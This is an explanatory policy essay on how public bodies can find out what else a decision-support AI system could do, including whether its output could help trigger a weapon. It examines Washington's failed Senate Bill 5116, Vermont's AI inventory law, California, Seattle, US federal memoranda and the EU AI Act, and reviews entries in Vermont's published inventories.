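# How Public Bodies Can Find Out What Else a Decision-Support AI System Could Do, Including Whether It Could Trigger a Weapon

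## Decision support, dual use and foreseeable capability

An automated decision system is software that uses data to make or support a public body's decisions. According to the opening findings of the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5116* (2021), governments and businesses were rapidly adopting such systems in criminal justice, health care, education, employment and public benefits. Armed forces have them too. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes military software that filters surveillance data, forecasts enemy movements and, in some reported cases, lists possible targets.

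A public body usually buys a system for one stated purpose, called its intended use, but most software can do more than that. A foreseeable capability is something the system could do outside its intended use that a reasonable assessor could predict. This includes uses that need only a changed setting or a new data link, but not uses that depend on a future invention. Many foreseeable capabilities are harmless, but a few are not, and the most serious is that the system's output could help set off a weapon.

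In a fictional example, a county buys software that finds people in drone video, to search for missing persons. The software scans each frame, draws a box around anything shaped like a person, and puts a confidence score and a map position beside the box. A search coordinator looks at the map and decides where to send a team. The same box and map position would also help a sheriff's deputy follow a suspect across open country, or help a crew guide an armed drone, and neither use would require rewriting the part of the software that finds people.

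### Supporting a decision and making one

A decision-support system is an automated decision system that informs a person's decision. The output of a final decision system takes effect without human intervention. The county's software, as bought, is decision support, because nothing happens until the coordinator sends somebody. A technician could then feed the map positions into the drone's autopilot, so that the drone leaves its search pattern and follows whoever it finds. The software would then determine where the drone goes, using the same detection code as before.

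Blanchard and Bruun divide decision support into describing, predicting and recommending, and a system may do one or all of these. In a search for a lost walker, software that marks human shapes is describing. If it also estimates where the walker will be by nightfall, it is predicting, and if it ranks the grid squares for the search team, it is recommending. The difference affects how many chances people have to catch a mistake. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a panel where Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made this point. He said that when a machine detects objects, human decision-makers review its findings and can notice errors, but when a machine selects actions, there is much less of a human buffer.

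Weapons are the clearest case of one system playing both roles. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which a human operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. In auto-fire it works as an autonomous weapon system, roughly a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command can determine what a system does more than its intrinsic properties do. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, mention a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that the firm advertises as able to keep targeting after a drone loses contact with its operator. Enemy jamming may then determine whether a person or the software completes the attack.

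Language models, the software behind chatbots, are at least as flexible. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists three ways a military can deploy one: as a chatbot that advises, as a system that suggests courses of action but cannot execute them, and as an agent with authority to act. A system that only suggests actions may need just access rights and an interface to another program to carry them out.

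Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law who spoke on the same panel as Pavlin, classed a system as "decision making" if it can connect to the physical equipment that enforces a decision, whether or not a human is in the loop. By that test, a Patriot in manual mode is a decision-making system, whereas under the definitions above it is decision support until somebody changes the mode. Taken literally, Klonowska's test is too broad, although it is more cautious and so appeals to a buyer worried about what a system might become. Almost any program that outputs data, including the county's, could connect to something. It seems better to classify systems by human intervention and to consider their connections separately.

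Human intervention can also be minimal. The SCHUFA judgment (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes the figure to a bank, which then accepts or refuses the application. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The CJEU held that where the bank "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score already counts as an automated decision under EU data protection law, even though the bank makes the final decision.

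That ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave, so it does not turn every risk score into a final decision. It concerns personal data and credit, and has no direct bearing on weapons. It does suggest checking how often the person departs from the output. If the county's coordinator sends a team to every box on the map and nowhere else, the coordinator adds little beyond delay. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, another speaker on the panel that Woodcock summarised, warned against the human as "rubber stamp" in decisions to end someone's life. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, pushes people towards that role.

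### What "dual use" means

In export control, dual-use items are those that can serve both civil and military purposes, including software, according to the official summary of the EU's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In ethics, the term often refers instead to technology that one person develops to help people and another uses to harm them.

The two senses of dual use overlap, but a military use can be helpful and a civilian use can be harmful. For example, an army could use person-finding software to recover its own wounded, and a county employee could use the same software to watch a former partner's house. An assessor who asks only about military use will miss the employee's misuse, and one who asks only about harm may miss an export restriction on benign software.

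In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) argues that even the helpful-and-harmful sense of "dual use" is too narrow. The report comes out of STEADFAST, a Dutch research project on drone swarms for military and first-responder operations, and is the closest real parallel to the county example. Longo argues that data, algorithms and categories move between settings, often with no single moment when anyone "weaponises" them. A system for mapping floods may later support border surveillance, and a method for spotting vulnerable people may help to pick out easy targets. Tools may also move the other way, as when police at home adopt coercive tools first tried in exceptional conditions. An assessor can use these examples to decide where to look, but Longo presents them only as possible trajectories, drawn from a selective review of the literature, and does not estimate how often they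 occur.

Some of Longo's questions for developers are easy to put to a vendor. Which labels does the interface use for people, and who defines them? Does the same data fusion (combining data from several sensors into one picture) locate both "victims" and "enemy forces"? In the county's case, if the settings menu already offers "suspect" next to "missing person", a user can switch from rescue to pursuit by choosing a different menu item.

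"Dual-use" has a third meaning in the law of war, and this causes real confusion. It describes an object that serves both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station that supplies a hospital and a barracks. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*, by Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, points out that the term has become common although international law does not recognise it as a legal category. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) likewise explains that an object is either a military objective or a civilian object, with no class in between. In this usage, the label describes the object under attack and implies nothing about the tool that found it. Drinkall's "Dual-use Target Rate" for language models in simulated wars therefore concerns the models' choice of targets, not whether the models themselves are dual-use technology.

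### Purpose, ability, permission and connection

Four facts about a system are easy to confuse: what it is meant to do, what it can do, what its users are allowed to do with it, and what it connects to.

The public body that acquires a system sets its intended use, as defined above. The EU's AI Act has a similar term, "intended purpose", but the provider sets it. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the provider's instructions, technical documentation and even sales materials count towards the intended purpose. The two may well differ. The county wants to find lost hikers, while the vendor may advertise "detection and tracking for public safety" in its brochure. An assessor can then use the brochure to identify capabilities that the county will receive without having asked for them.

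A system's software and hardware determine what it can do, whatever its stated purpose. Software that can follow suspects can still do so when a policy forbids it. Law, contract, policy and the chain of command determine which uses are permitted. As Wood and colleagues observe, a system itself will rarely indicate whether its use is permissible, because context and limits on use matter far more.

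A system's connection to a weapon is the fact most likely to be missing from the paperwork. Blanchard and Bruun count this connectivity among a system's "affordances", the hardware and software specifications that determine its range of possible actions. A public body has good reason to list it separately, because the vendor decides what the software can do, while the agency's own technicians, or a partner agency's, often decide where its output goes.

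Each of the four can change without the others. If the vendor sends an update that lets the software recognise the same person across several flights, the county has a new capability under the old purpose and rules. If the county board agrees to lend the drones to the sheriff, the permission changes but the software does not. If a technician starts forwarding map positions automatically to a regional command system to avoid retyping them, that creates a new connection. The county bought nothing in any of these cases, so a check that runs only at purchase would miss them all.

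The replies "It's for search and rescue" and "Our policy forbids that" therefore don't answer whether the software could guide a weapon, and "It isn't connected to one" describes only the current setup.

### Harm from the combination of parts

The county's detector finds human shapes in a picture but cannot aim anything. The position comes from the drone's satellite receiver and the angle of its camera. A message link carries the position to another agency, where a program accepts it as a point to fly to and a crew with the authority to use force acts on it. This is a path to a weapon, meaning the chain of software, connections, permissions and human steps by which an output could lead to a weapon being used. Someone who inspected each part separately could pass them all and miss the path.

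The AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as the European Commission reproduces it, covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider who has tested a product only in isolation has therefore not covered the whole definition.

Commercial products already combine several models and data sources. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Some of its models track objects in images, and others search text for hostile actors and their locations. By Palantir's account, the platform can also alert operators when user-defined conditions are met. Wood and colleagues rely partly on company marketing for these details,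 but they judge the platform likely to be a core contributor to strikes. Testing the image model alone would reveal little about that contribution, because much depends on the rules the customer writes.

A decision-support system can also cause harm without a weapon. Longo discusses drones that sort casualties by urgency. In one experiment Longo cites, heart-rate readings from a drone failed in a third of recordings, and motion, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. If the display reduces this to a single confidence score, the operator can't see the weakness. If the log then records only the operator's approval, it omits the weakness too, and when a casualty dies the record makes the operator appear responsible. Fixing only the display or only the log would leave the other problem in place.

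Thinking in combinations has no natural stopping point, because with enough extra parts even a spreadsheet or a two-way radio can lie on a path to a weapon. Foreseeability has to set the limit. A path deserves attention when it is short, when the interfaces for it already exist, and when someone within reach of the system has a reason to complete it. Assessors will disagree over borderline cases, but the county's software clearly deserves attention because its ordinary output is a person's location.

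### Who asks, and what each can see

A buying agency knows its own purpose, staff and networks, but it learns about the software mainly from the vendor's documents and demonstrations. The contract may keep it from learning more. The Washington State Legislature wrote in its bill that vendors may insist on restrictive terms that undermine government transparency. The CJEU likewise noted in SCHUFA that a bank relying on a credit score generally does not have the information about how the credit agency produced it.

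A review office, which approves or refuses what agencies propose, is further removed from the software than the agency is. It works largely from what the agency files, and if the agency never learned that the software can follow a moving person, it won't have reported it. An auditor can compare the original paperwork with settings, logs and staff habits that didn't exist when the others looked, but usually comes only after the system has been running for some time, which is a disadvantage.

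A defence ministry can see the weapons, command links and rules of engagement, which a civilian office cannot. But when it buys commercial software, it may know as little about the inside of the model as the county does. The vendor knows the model well but knows very little about its customers' networks. In the county's case, the technician who set up the link to the regional command system is the person most likely to know that map positions now flow there, but may never have seen the form on which the county described the software's capabilities.

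## What laws require agencies to disclose about unplanned capabilities

Legislators can require the county to ask that technician. Substitute Senate Bill 5116, which the Washington State Legislature took up in 2021 but never enacted, would have come close to doing so. It would have required an agency to write an "algorithmic accountability report" before using an automated decision system. Under section 5(6)(b), the report would have had to explain the system's general capabilities, including any "reasonably foreseeable capabilities" beyond the agency's intended use, and state whether the system "is used or may be used to deploy or trigger any weapon". Two related Washington bills also explicitly covered weapons, but the Vermont and California laws described below do not.

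### A narrow ban and a wide duty to report

Section 4(1) of the same bill banned agencies from developing, buying or using a *final* decision system to deploy or trigger a weapon. The reporting duty in section 5(6)(b) was much broader, applying to every automated decision system, including those that only inform a person.

Section 4(1) would have forbidden the county's person-finding software from steering an armed drone that fires by itself. If the software instead shows a map position to a deputy, who then decides to shoot, the ban doesn't apply, but the county would still have had to report the weapon use. If the software has no link to any weapon, the county's answer depends on the hardest question in the bill, which is how broadly to read "may be used".

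There is a sensible case for making the ban narrower than the duty to report. A loosely worded ban could outlaw police tools that no legislator had in mind, while a loosely worded duty to report mostly takes up staff time. But the definition of a final decision system set no minimum for what the human had to do, so any human intervention was enough to take a system out of the ban. The software would have been permitted under section 4(1) even if a deputy fired at every box on the screen. The bill also left "weapon" undefined, and on an ordinary reading "any weapon" includes a police stun gun as well as a missile.

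The bill's definition of an automated decision system could have excluded the county's software. The original version covered software designed to aid decisions affecting any resident's welfare or rights (Washington State Legislature, 2021), which plainly include decisions in a search for a lost hiker. The substitute covered only systems behind decisions that cause one resident to be treated differently from another in their dealings with government. Lawyers could argue either way about whether sending a team to one hillside before another counts. Both definitions depend on the decisions the software serves, so an agency might never have had to answer the bill's question about weapons for a system with a harmless first use and a dangerous second one.

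### Approval, public comment and audit

An agency would have needed a review office's approval before using any system introduced after 1 January 2024. The office would have had to post the report online and take public comments for at least 30 days. Those comments could have helped catch errors, because someone who had used the same product elsewhere might have contradicted a county that reported no tracking function.

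The office then had to decide whether the system's *intended use* met the minimum standards in section 4. Those standards deal with discrimination, notice, appeals and access for testing, and the only one about weapons is the ban on final decision systems. So if the county had reported that deputies could use its software to aim weapons, but intended only to look for hikers, the office would have had no express ground to refuse. But it could have changed the rules in the report before approving it, and the county would have had to follow them when using the system. A careful reviewer might have forbidden the county to forward map positions outside the search team, but the Washington State Legislature did not require this.

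For a county system, the reviewer would have been the county's chief information officer or another department head picked by the county executive. The original bill had given every review to the state's chief information officer. A county officer is more likely to know about the regional command system, but answers to the same executive as the people who want the software.

Agencies buying before 2024 only had to file a report a month in advance, and the review offices would have audited a selection of those systems. From 2024, the offices had to run annual audits covering compliance with the approved report, suspected violations, systematic problems such as bias, and recommendations. These audits would have caught the technician's new data link if the report prohibited it. Otherwise, the link would have broken no rule, and auditors were not specifically required to look for capabilities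 that had appeared since approval.

A clause on access was more useful for finding such capabilities. It required vendors to make each system, and the data behind it, freely available for testing by the agency or independent parties before, during and after deployment, and it prohibited nondisclosure terms that interfered with testing. Its examples of what testers might look for were bias, inaccuracy and unequal effects. No provision required anyone to test what else the software could do, but agencies would have had the right to do so.

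### Where the weapon question came from

Senate Bill 5527, the forerunner, went to a Senate committee on 23 January 2019 and had the same status a year later, according to LegiScan's *WA SB5527* (2019). Its House companion, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1655* (2019), contained the ban on final decision systems triggering weapons but no separate question about weapons. A House committee soon replaced that text with *Substitute House Bill 1655* (2019). After Senate Bill 5116 failed, its sponsor tried again with the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5356* (2023). All four versions below include the wording on reasonably foreseeable capabilities.

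| Version | Ban on final decision systems triggering weapons | Question about weapon use | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Bill 1655 (January 2019) | Yes | No | Approval by the state's chief privacy officer |
| Substitute House Bill 1655 (February 2019) | No | Yes | None; the state compiles an inventory |
| Substitute Senate Bill 5116 (2021) | Yes | Yes | Filing at first, approval from 2024 |
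| Senate Bill 5356 (2023) | No | Yes | Filing at first, a review board's finding from 2026 |

The committee removed the bill's ban on using these systems to trigger weapons, and the same version was the first to include a question about whether a system could do so. *House Bill Report HB 1655* (2019) lists the ban's removal among the committee's changes, along with the removal of the approval process and the right to sue. Legislators seem to have settled for the question as a substitute for the ban they first intended.

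The same staff report summarises testimony from James McMahan of the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs, who said that humans already make the decisions in law enforcement and that an algorithm's output is at best an investigatory lead. If McMahan was right, the weapon ban would not have changed policing in 2019, and the duty to report on support systems would have been the only part of the weapons wording to affect police forces.

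### How the bill died

The Association of Washington Cities opposed Senate Bill 5116. In *Senate looks to create new requirements for automated decision systems* (2022), it objected to the staff time needed to review existing systems, higher costs for future ones, reporting the state would not fund, state rules made without local input, and wider civil liability. The substitute bill let an injured person ask a court to stop a violation, declare what the law required, or order an agency to comply, but did not mention money damages. The association also told its members that the bill would prohibit any automated decision system that "may impact an individual". This was wrong for most decision-support systems, which agencies could have used after reporting on them.

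Other witnesses worried about the bill's scope and asked whether its definition would cover DNA and fingerprint analysis, red-light cameras and polygraph machines, according to *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2022). The sponsor scaled the bill back, with staged deadlines and a new review board, and the Senate's Ways and Means Committee heard it on 31 January 2022. The committee scheduled a vote for 7 February but took no action, according to BillTrack50's *WA SB5116* (2021), and the bill was dead by 10 March.

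Jon Pincus, who had served on a state work group about automated decisions and testified for the bill, describes the opposition to it in The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state (UPDATED)* (2023). Pincus reports that the Governor's Office testified that the bill could endanger systems the state depends on, and that the state's chief privacy officer also opposed it. Pincus puts the estimated two-year cost at $8.5 million in 2021 and $23 million by 2023. Pincus is an advocate, and the officials might explain their opposition differently, but the cost figures are consistent with the cities' complaint. Senate Bill 5356 ended in much the same way when its committee let a deadline pass in February 2023. Washington State Legislature staff noted that the Governor had meanwhile directed the state's technology agency to draw up a preliminary inventory.

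None of these objections was about weapons or unplanned capabilities, so the bill's failure is poor evidence that agencies couldn't have answered whether a system could trigger a weapon. It does suggest that a requirement to answer that question will be hard to pass in a bill that imposes many other duties.

### Vermont's question about independence

Vermont did pass a law, *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory* (section 3305 of Title 3 of the state's statutes), which took effect on 1 July 2022. The advocacy group VPIRG, in *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, quoted the bill's lead sponsor as saying that the House had passed it unanimously after a year of committee testimony. Much of the law's wording matches Washington's substitute House bill so closely that direct borrowing or a shared model seems likely.

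Vermont's Agency of Digital Services must list every automated decision system that state government develops, uses or buys, including each system's reasonably foreseeable capabilities outside its proposed use. The agency must also report whether the system "is used or may be used for independent decision-making powers" and how those decisions affect residents, where Washington's text instead covers weapons.

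The two questions apply to different systems. Software that closes benefit claims by itself acts independently but involves no weapon. The county's detector, on a screen in front of an armed deputy, could contribute to a shooting without deciding anything independently. A Vermont official who asked only about independence would miss the detector. The official should still list "could guide a weapon" among its foreseeable capabilities, but would have to think of that without being prompted.

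Section 3305 has other gaps. Washington's reports had to give a system's name, vendor and version, but Vermont's inventory needs only the name and vendor. New versions are one of the most common ways for software to gain a capability. The section contains no ban or approval step. It also covers only state government, so a Vermont town could buy the county's software without anyone listing it. The section is broader than Washington's 2021 substitute in one respect, because it counts a system that supports any government decision, whether or not residents are treated differently as a result.

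Two Vermont representatives tried to strengthen the inventory with H.752, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services* (2026). The bill would have added "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to the inventory, along with the safeguards against it and any risks to public health or safety. If the agency found that a system posed unreasonable safety risks, or was likely to be misused and lacked proper safeguards, it would have had to ask the department concerned, in writing, to stop using the system. The department could apparently have declined, since the bill did not provide for an order. The state's online statutes, which cover the 2026 session, show none of these additions.

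H.752 would rightly have kept the older wording on capabilities, because a question about misuse alone would leave out lawful uses beyond the one proposed for the software. For example, a Vermont agency might lend its drones to the state police for a manhunt.

### California and Seattle

California's *Government Code section 11546.45.5* required the state's Department of Technology to list all *high-risk* automated decision systems by 1 September 2024. The department must also report on the list every year from 2025 until the reporting duty lapses in 2029. A system is high-risk if an agency uses it to assist or replace decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, health care or criminal justice. As of April 2025, the section contained no question about weapons or foreseeable capabilities.

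The inventory must describe any decision the system "can make or support". This probably means actual or proposed uses, because the same item also covers the intended benefits "of that use" and alternatives to it. Even if "can" includes decisions that nobody plans to hand over, a system is listed only because of the decisions it already assists or is meant to assist. A mapping tool that an agency uses only to plan roads would probably never appear, even if it could also direct a police drone.

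Seattle's surveillance ordinance is a stronger check than Vermont's, because elected members vote on each purchase, but it has a similar limit. City departments must write a surveillance impact report, consult the public and get the City Council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The ordinance covers only technology designed or primarily intended for surveillance, so a vendor's or department's account of the main purpose can determine whether anyone writes a report. Software bought to find lost hikers might not be covered, even though it can also follow a suspect.

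### Federal memoranda and physical force

US federal agencies work under memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget. M-24-10, issued in March 2024, presumed AI to be "safety-impacting" if an agency used it, or expected to use it, to control or significantly influence the application of kinetic force. The agency then had to assess the system's impact, test it in realistic conditions, and apply other safeguards. The impact assessment had to consider how the AI might fail, both on its own and because of its users or surroundings.

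M-25-21 replaced that memorandum in April 2025. It has a single category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. Its presumed high-impact uses include attack or active defence, and the movement of robots or vehicles, where these could seriously injure people. The newer test seems somewhat narrower for decision support, because a detector that is one of five sources a commander consults might "significantly influence" the use of force without being a principal basis for it.

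Both memoranda exempt AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems to include systems used to command military forces and systems integral to a weapon. The closer a system is to a military weapon, the more likely it is to fall outside these rules. So the provisions on force matter mainly for civilian agencies with armed officers, such as border and police agencies. Weapons law imposes separate duties on armed forces.

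Neither memorandum includes a question like Washington's. Their safeguards depend on how an agency uses AI or expects to use it. An agency that bought the county's software for rescue work, and had no plans to share it, would not need to treat it as a tool for applying force. This keeps the workload down, but the safeguards on force would apply only once somebody at the agency began to expect that use.

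### The EU AI Act and the military boundary

The EU's AI Act makes the vendor responsible for more of the work. The provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes predictable interaction with other systems. It must also tell the buyer about circumstances, in normal use or such misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

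Washington's bill assigned the same kind of question to the buying agency, which knows its own networks better than any vendor does. A vendor in Munich can hardly foresee a particular county technician's data link, but it can foresee that customers will export coordinates, since it built the export function. The European duty also covers only high-risk systems. The Act lists software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk, so the county's product might qualify, depending on how the vendor describes it.

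The Act does not apply to AI placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, address systems that have both military and civilian uses. If an army's person-finding software goes to a civilian rescue service, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the rescue service should make sure that the software complies. The Act also covers products sold for both civilian and military purposes. If an army uses a civilian product for military purposes, the Act does not apply to that use.

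It is unclear whether the provider of a civilian rescue system must consider that an army might use it to find targets. The definition of foreseeable misuse contains no exception for military misuse, and the provider assesses the risks while the product is still a civilian one. But it would be odd for the Act to regulate, through the risk assessment, a use that it expressly excludes. The provider does seem to have to consider misuse by a police force or an armed group, because that isn't use by an army and the exclusion may not apply. For use by a national army, the exclusion probably prevails, so the provider would not have to consider it.

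The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and under its original timetable most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as policing and emergency dispatch, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Agencies should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act, because many guides still give the 2024 timetable.

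### Foreseeable by whom, when and from what

Lawyers usually read "reasonably foreseeable" as an objective test of what a reasonable person in that position would have predicted. Senate Bill 5116 did not specify whose position to use. A purchasing clerk who has seen one demonstration may foresee only searches for lost hikers, while an engineer who works with drone video would quickly foresee that the software could also be used to pursue people. If the clerk's view set the standard, an agency could shorten its report by keeping its staff ignorant. It makes more sense to expect an agency to disclose what it would predict after asking someone who understands the software.

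Senate Bill 5356 covered this in more detail than any of the other state texts and set two standards. For a new purchase, the agency had to use what it already knew and also "conduct reasonable investigatory due diligence", such as asking the vendor for any studies. For a system already in use, the agency could report only information it already held, the "actual direct knowledge contained in the files". In the bill's example, a vendor claims to have examined a system for bias. An agency that had never seen the study had to report that the vendor made the claim, not that the examination took place.

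That rule works well for claims about the past, and any agency could adopt it immediately. It works badly for foreseeable capabilities, because an agency's files seldom contain predictions about what software could do. If the county's file contained the brochure with "detection and tracking for public safety", the county could report that the vendor advertises tracking. If the file held only an invoice, the county could leave tracking out and still follow the rule. The bill let agencies add outside information but didn't require them to. The due-diligence rule would have been better for systems already in use, since they are the most likely to have gained new settings and connections.

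The 2023 bill's strongest evidence requirement would have made a qualified independent party evaluate high-risk systems for accuracy and bias, but not for what else they could do. Any answer about whether a system could trigger a weapon would therefore have depended on the agency's own statement, which would often have been based on the vendor's.

A report written before purchase can reflect only the products, interfaces and partners that exist at the time, so its date matters. Under Washington's 2021 bill, the report named a version of the software. One could argue that a later version needed a new report, but no clause provided for one. The EU's rules require the provider of a high-risk system to keep its risk assessment up to date throughout the system's life, which involves monitoring. The date also matters because once a drone has followed the wrong person, everyone will feel that they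 could have predicted it. An agency can protect itself, and help whoever investigates, by recording the date of its answer, whom it asked and which documents it had.

### How far "may be used" reaches

In section 5(6)(b), reading "may" as possibility fits the text better than reading it as permission, because the phrase is part of an item on general capabilities and a separate item already covers who will use the system and under what rules. If "may" meant permission, the county could answer no as soon as its policy forbade weapon use, even though the policy wouldn't change what the software can do.

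Reading "capability" as anything a system could possibly do fits better, but almost every system then qualifies. A weather forecast can help a gunner, and a staff rota can show who is on duty at the armoury. If every agency has to answer yes, a reviewer learns nothing from the answer. Excessive breadth also causes political problems. The Nexus of Privacy quotes a report in The Markup, a technology news outlet, that opponents of similar bills had in some cases claimed the bills would stop officials from using calculators and spreadsheets.

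The verbs "deploy or trigger" narrow the question slightly. Triggering a weapon seems to mean more than helping the person who fires it, which would exclude a weather forecast. But the verbs can't be read too strictly, because the reporting duty covers support systems, which by definition leave the decision to a person. If "trigger" meant setting off a weapon with no human involved, the question would hardly apply to support systems, except where someone might convert one into a final decision system.

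One workable way to read "may be used" is to apply the standard from the first half of the same sentence. A system then "may be used" to trigger a weapon if a reasonable assessor could predict a path to a weapon that needs only existing interfaces or routine changes, and if someone with access would have a plausible reason to complete it. The staff rota does not meet this test, but the county's detector does, because it outputs a person's position in a form that other programs accept, and the sheriff has armed deputies.

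The best textual argument against this narrow reading is that the drafters applied "reasonably foreseeable" to capabilities but did not repeat it in the next clause, which begins "and whether". They may have wanted a stricter question about weapons. The narrow reading also lets the agency decide which paths are plausible, and an agency that wants the software will find most of them implausible. An unlikely path to a weapon may be worth reporting even when an unlikely path to a parking error is not. Answering yes too often does little harm when the only consequence is disclosure.

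These objections have merit, but they apply mostly to a bare yes or no. The narrow reading is better for deciding which box to tick, as long as the agency must explain a "no". The county could write that its software gives the map position of any person it detects, and that the drone's autopilot and the regional command system both accept such positions. It could add that no link to a weapon exists on the date of the report, but that a technician could forward positions to an armed unit by changing a setting. A reviewer could act on that answer, for example by making approval depend on who may change the setting.

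## What official inventories and audits have found

Agencies have seldom written anything that useful about their real systems. Vermont requires its agencies to list unplanned capabilities, and the most common entry is "None". California's agencies at first declared no high-risk systems. Washington's Department of Corrections answered 15 questions about one of its systems, but none of them was about what else the system could do.

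### Fifteen questions in Washington

In 2021, while Senate Bill 5116 was pending, Washington's legislators set aside $12,000 for a workgroup on how state agencies should review automated decision systems. According to the Washington Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision-Making Systems Workgroup Report* (2021), the group brought together agency staff, academics and advocates, met ten times, and picked one system, WA ONE, to examine closely. The Department of Corrections uses WA ONE to sort about 27,000 people, in prison or under supervision, by their risk of reoffending. The result is the main factor in how often an officer contacts someone supervised in the community.

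The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) drafted the 15 questions and the workgroup approved them. They covered the system's name, vendor and version, the decisions it is used for, its data, who can examine the algorithm, tests for bias, known errors, appeals and cost. The last question was how long the other 14 had taken to answer, and the department reported 15.5 staff hours.

None of the questions dealt with weapons or with capabilities beyond the intended use, although the pending bill would have made agencies report on both. The closest question was about which decisions the department uses the system to make, and the department replied that WA ONE sets risk levels, treatment priorities and supervision. The gap may exist because the legislature's instructions concentrate on discrimination, public notice, appeals and data storage. But members of the group did worry about how people would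 share and use the risk scores, and a question about foreseeable capabilities would have covered this. For example, police planning an arrest might look up a person's score before deciding how many armed officers to send. The report contains no sign that any police did so, and the department may have had a good answer if asked.

The department's answers were also incomplete. It gave the system's name and vendor but no version, and it described cost figures as "not readily available". Its own staff could examine the algorithm only "to a certain extent", because the vendor claimed it as proprietary. On bias, the department cited analyses done during development. The workgroup called this a "simple assertion", because the vendor had done the analyses itself and published none of them. An agency with a newly bought product will usually know less than Corrections, which had been running WA ONE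 since December 2017 and did its own maintenance.

The 15.5-hour figure is useful because opponents of these laws often complain about staff time. At that rate, a hundred systems would take 1,550 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. But Corrections answered mostly from what its staff already knew, and finding out what a system could do takes longer than writing down what it does. The workgroup seems to have recognised this, since its sample scheme for sorting reviews suggested the ACLU's questions for simple systems and a professional or outside assessment for complex ones, such as those using machine learning. The county's person-finding software would need the outside assessment.

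### Vermont's "None"

Since 2022, Vermont officials have had to report AI systems' reasonably foreseeable capabilities outside their proposed use. In December 2022, the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2022) listed 11 systems. The agency's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) listed 16, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) listed 26. The table sorts the entries by what officials wrote about these capabilities.

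| Inventory | Systems | Names a capability | "None" or "No" | Blank, missing or "nan" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| January 2025 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| January 2026 | 26 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

The inventory more than doubled, while the number of entries that name a capability rose from four to six. Most of the remaining growth is in entries marked "None", and there is reason to doubt that anyone checked. Seven systems had a blank in this field in 2022. Six were still listed under the same names in January 2025, all marked "None". The entries don't record who made the change or how, so it could have come from an engineer who had studied each product or a clerk filling in blanks.

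Other details suggest that nobody checked the entries closely. Four entries in 2026 read "nan", short for "not a number", which data software prints when a cell is empty. One of these is for TestIM, a tool for testing websites. A year earlier, its entry listed the ability to generate tests from a description of a system. The entry for Brainware, a document sorter, gives its general capabilities as "Not yet in use" in all three inventories. For OnBase OCR, which turns scanned documents into text, the 2026 answer on foreseeable capabilities is "In use in multiple agencies", which describes where the tool is used rather than what it could do.

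The entries for general-purpose text tools are the hardest to believe. Microsoft's M365 Copilot drafts, summarises and analyses material across Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, yet the 2026 inventory lists no foreseeable capabilities for it beyond the proposed use. The entry for Azure OpenAI, a service for building similar tools, is "Unknown". For ChatVT, the state's own chatbot, officials foresaw more integration with other state applications. These three products overlap heavily, so the entries probably differ because of who filled in the form. "Unknown" is the better answer for Azure OpenAI, because a legislator can at least see from it that the assessment still has to be done.

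One of the other good answers concerns VMware's vRealize Operations, which recommends changes to the state's computer network. Officials noted in every inventory that it could also make those changes automatically, so they foresaw that a decision-support system could become a final decision system. Changing server settings won't lead to a shooting, but an assessor would want the same kind of information about the county's drones.

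An honest answer can also miss the uses that matter. The University of Vermont developed a system for the state's Agency of Transportation that finds traffic signs in road images. According to its entry, the software can track objects across images and estimate their distance and bearing from the camera. Officials foresaw that it could learn to find "other roadside assets, like guardrail or pavement markings". If retraining for guardrails is foreseeable, retraining for pedestrians is too, and software that gives a pedestrian's distance and bearing would be similar to the county's detector. Nobody could follow a person with the present system, because the state collects the images in annual surveys, but a live camera could make that possible. The officials work on roads and thought of other road uses, so the omission wasn't necessarily deliberate.

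The entries closest to law enforcement concern two DriveWyze systems that screen trucks before weigh stations. In the field for foreseeable capabilities, officials wrote that the systems collect data around the clock, even when the stations are closed, and that this helps with "targeted enforcement decisions". That sounds like something the systems already do, so officials appear to have disclosed a second present use, which is arguably more valuable than a prediction.

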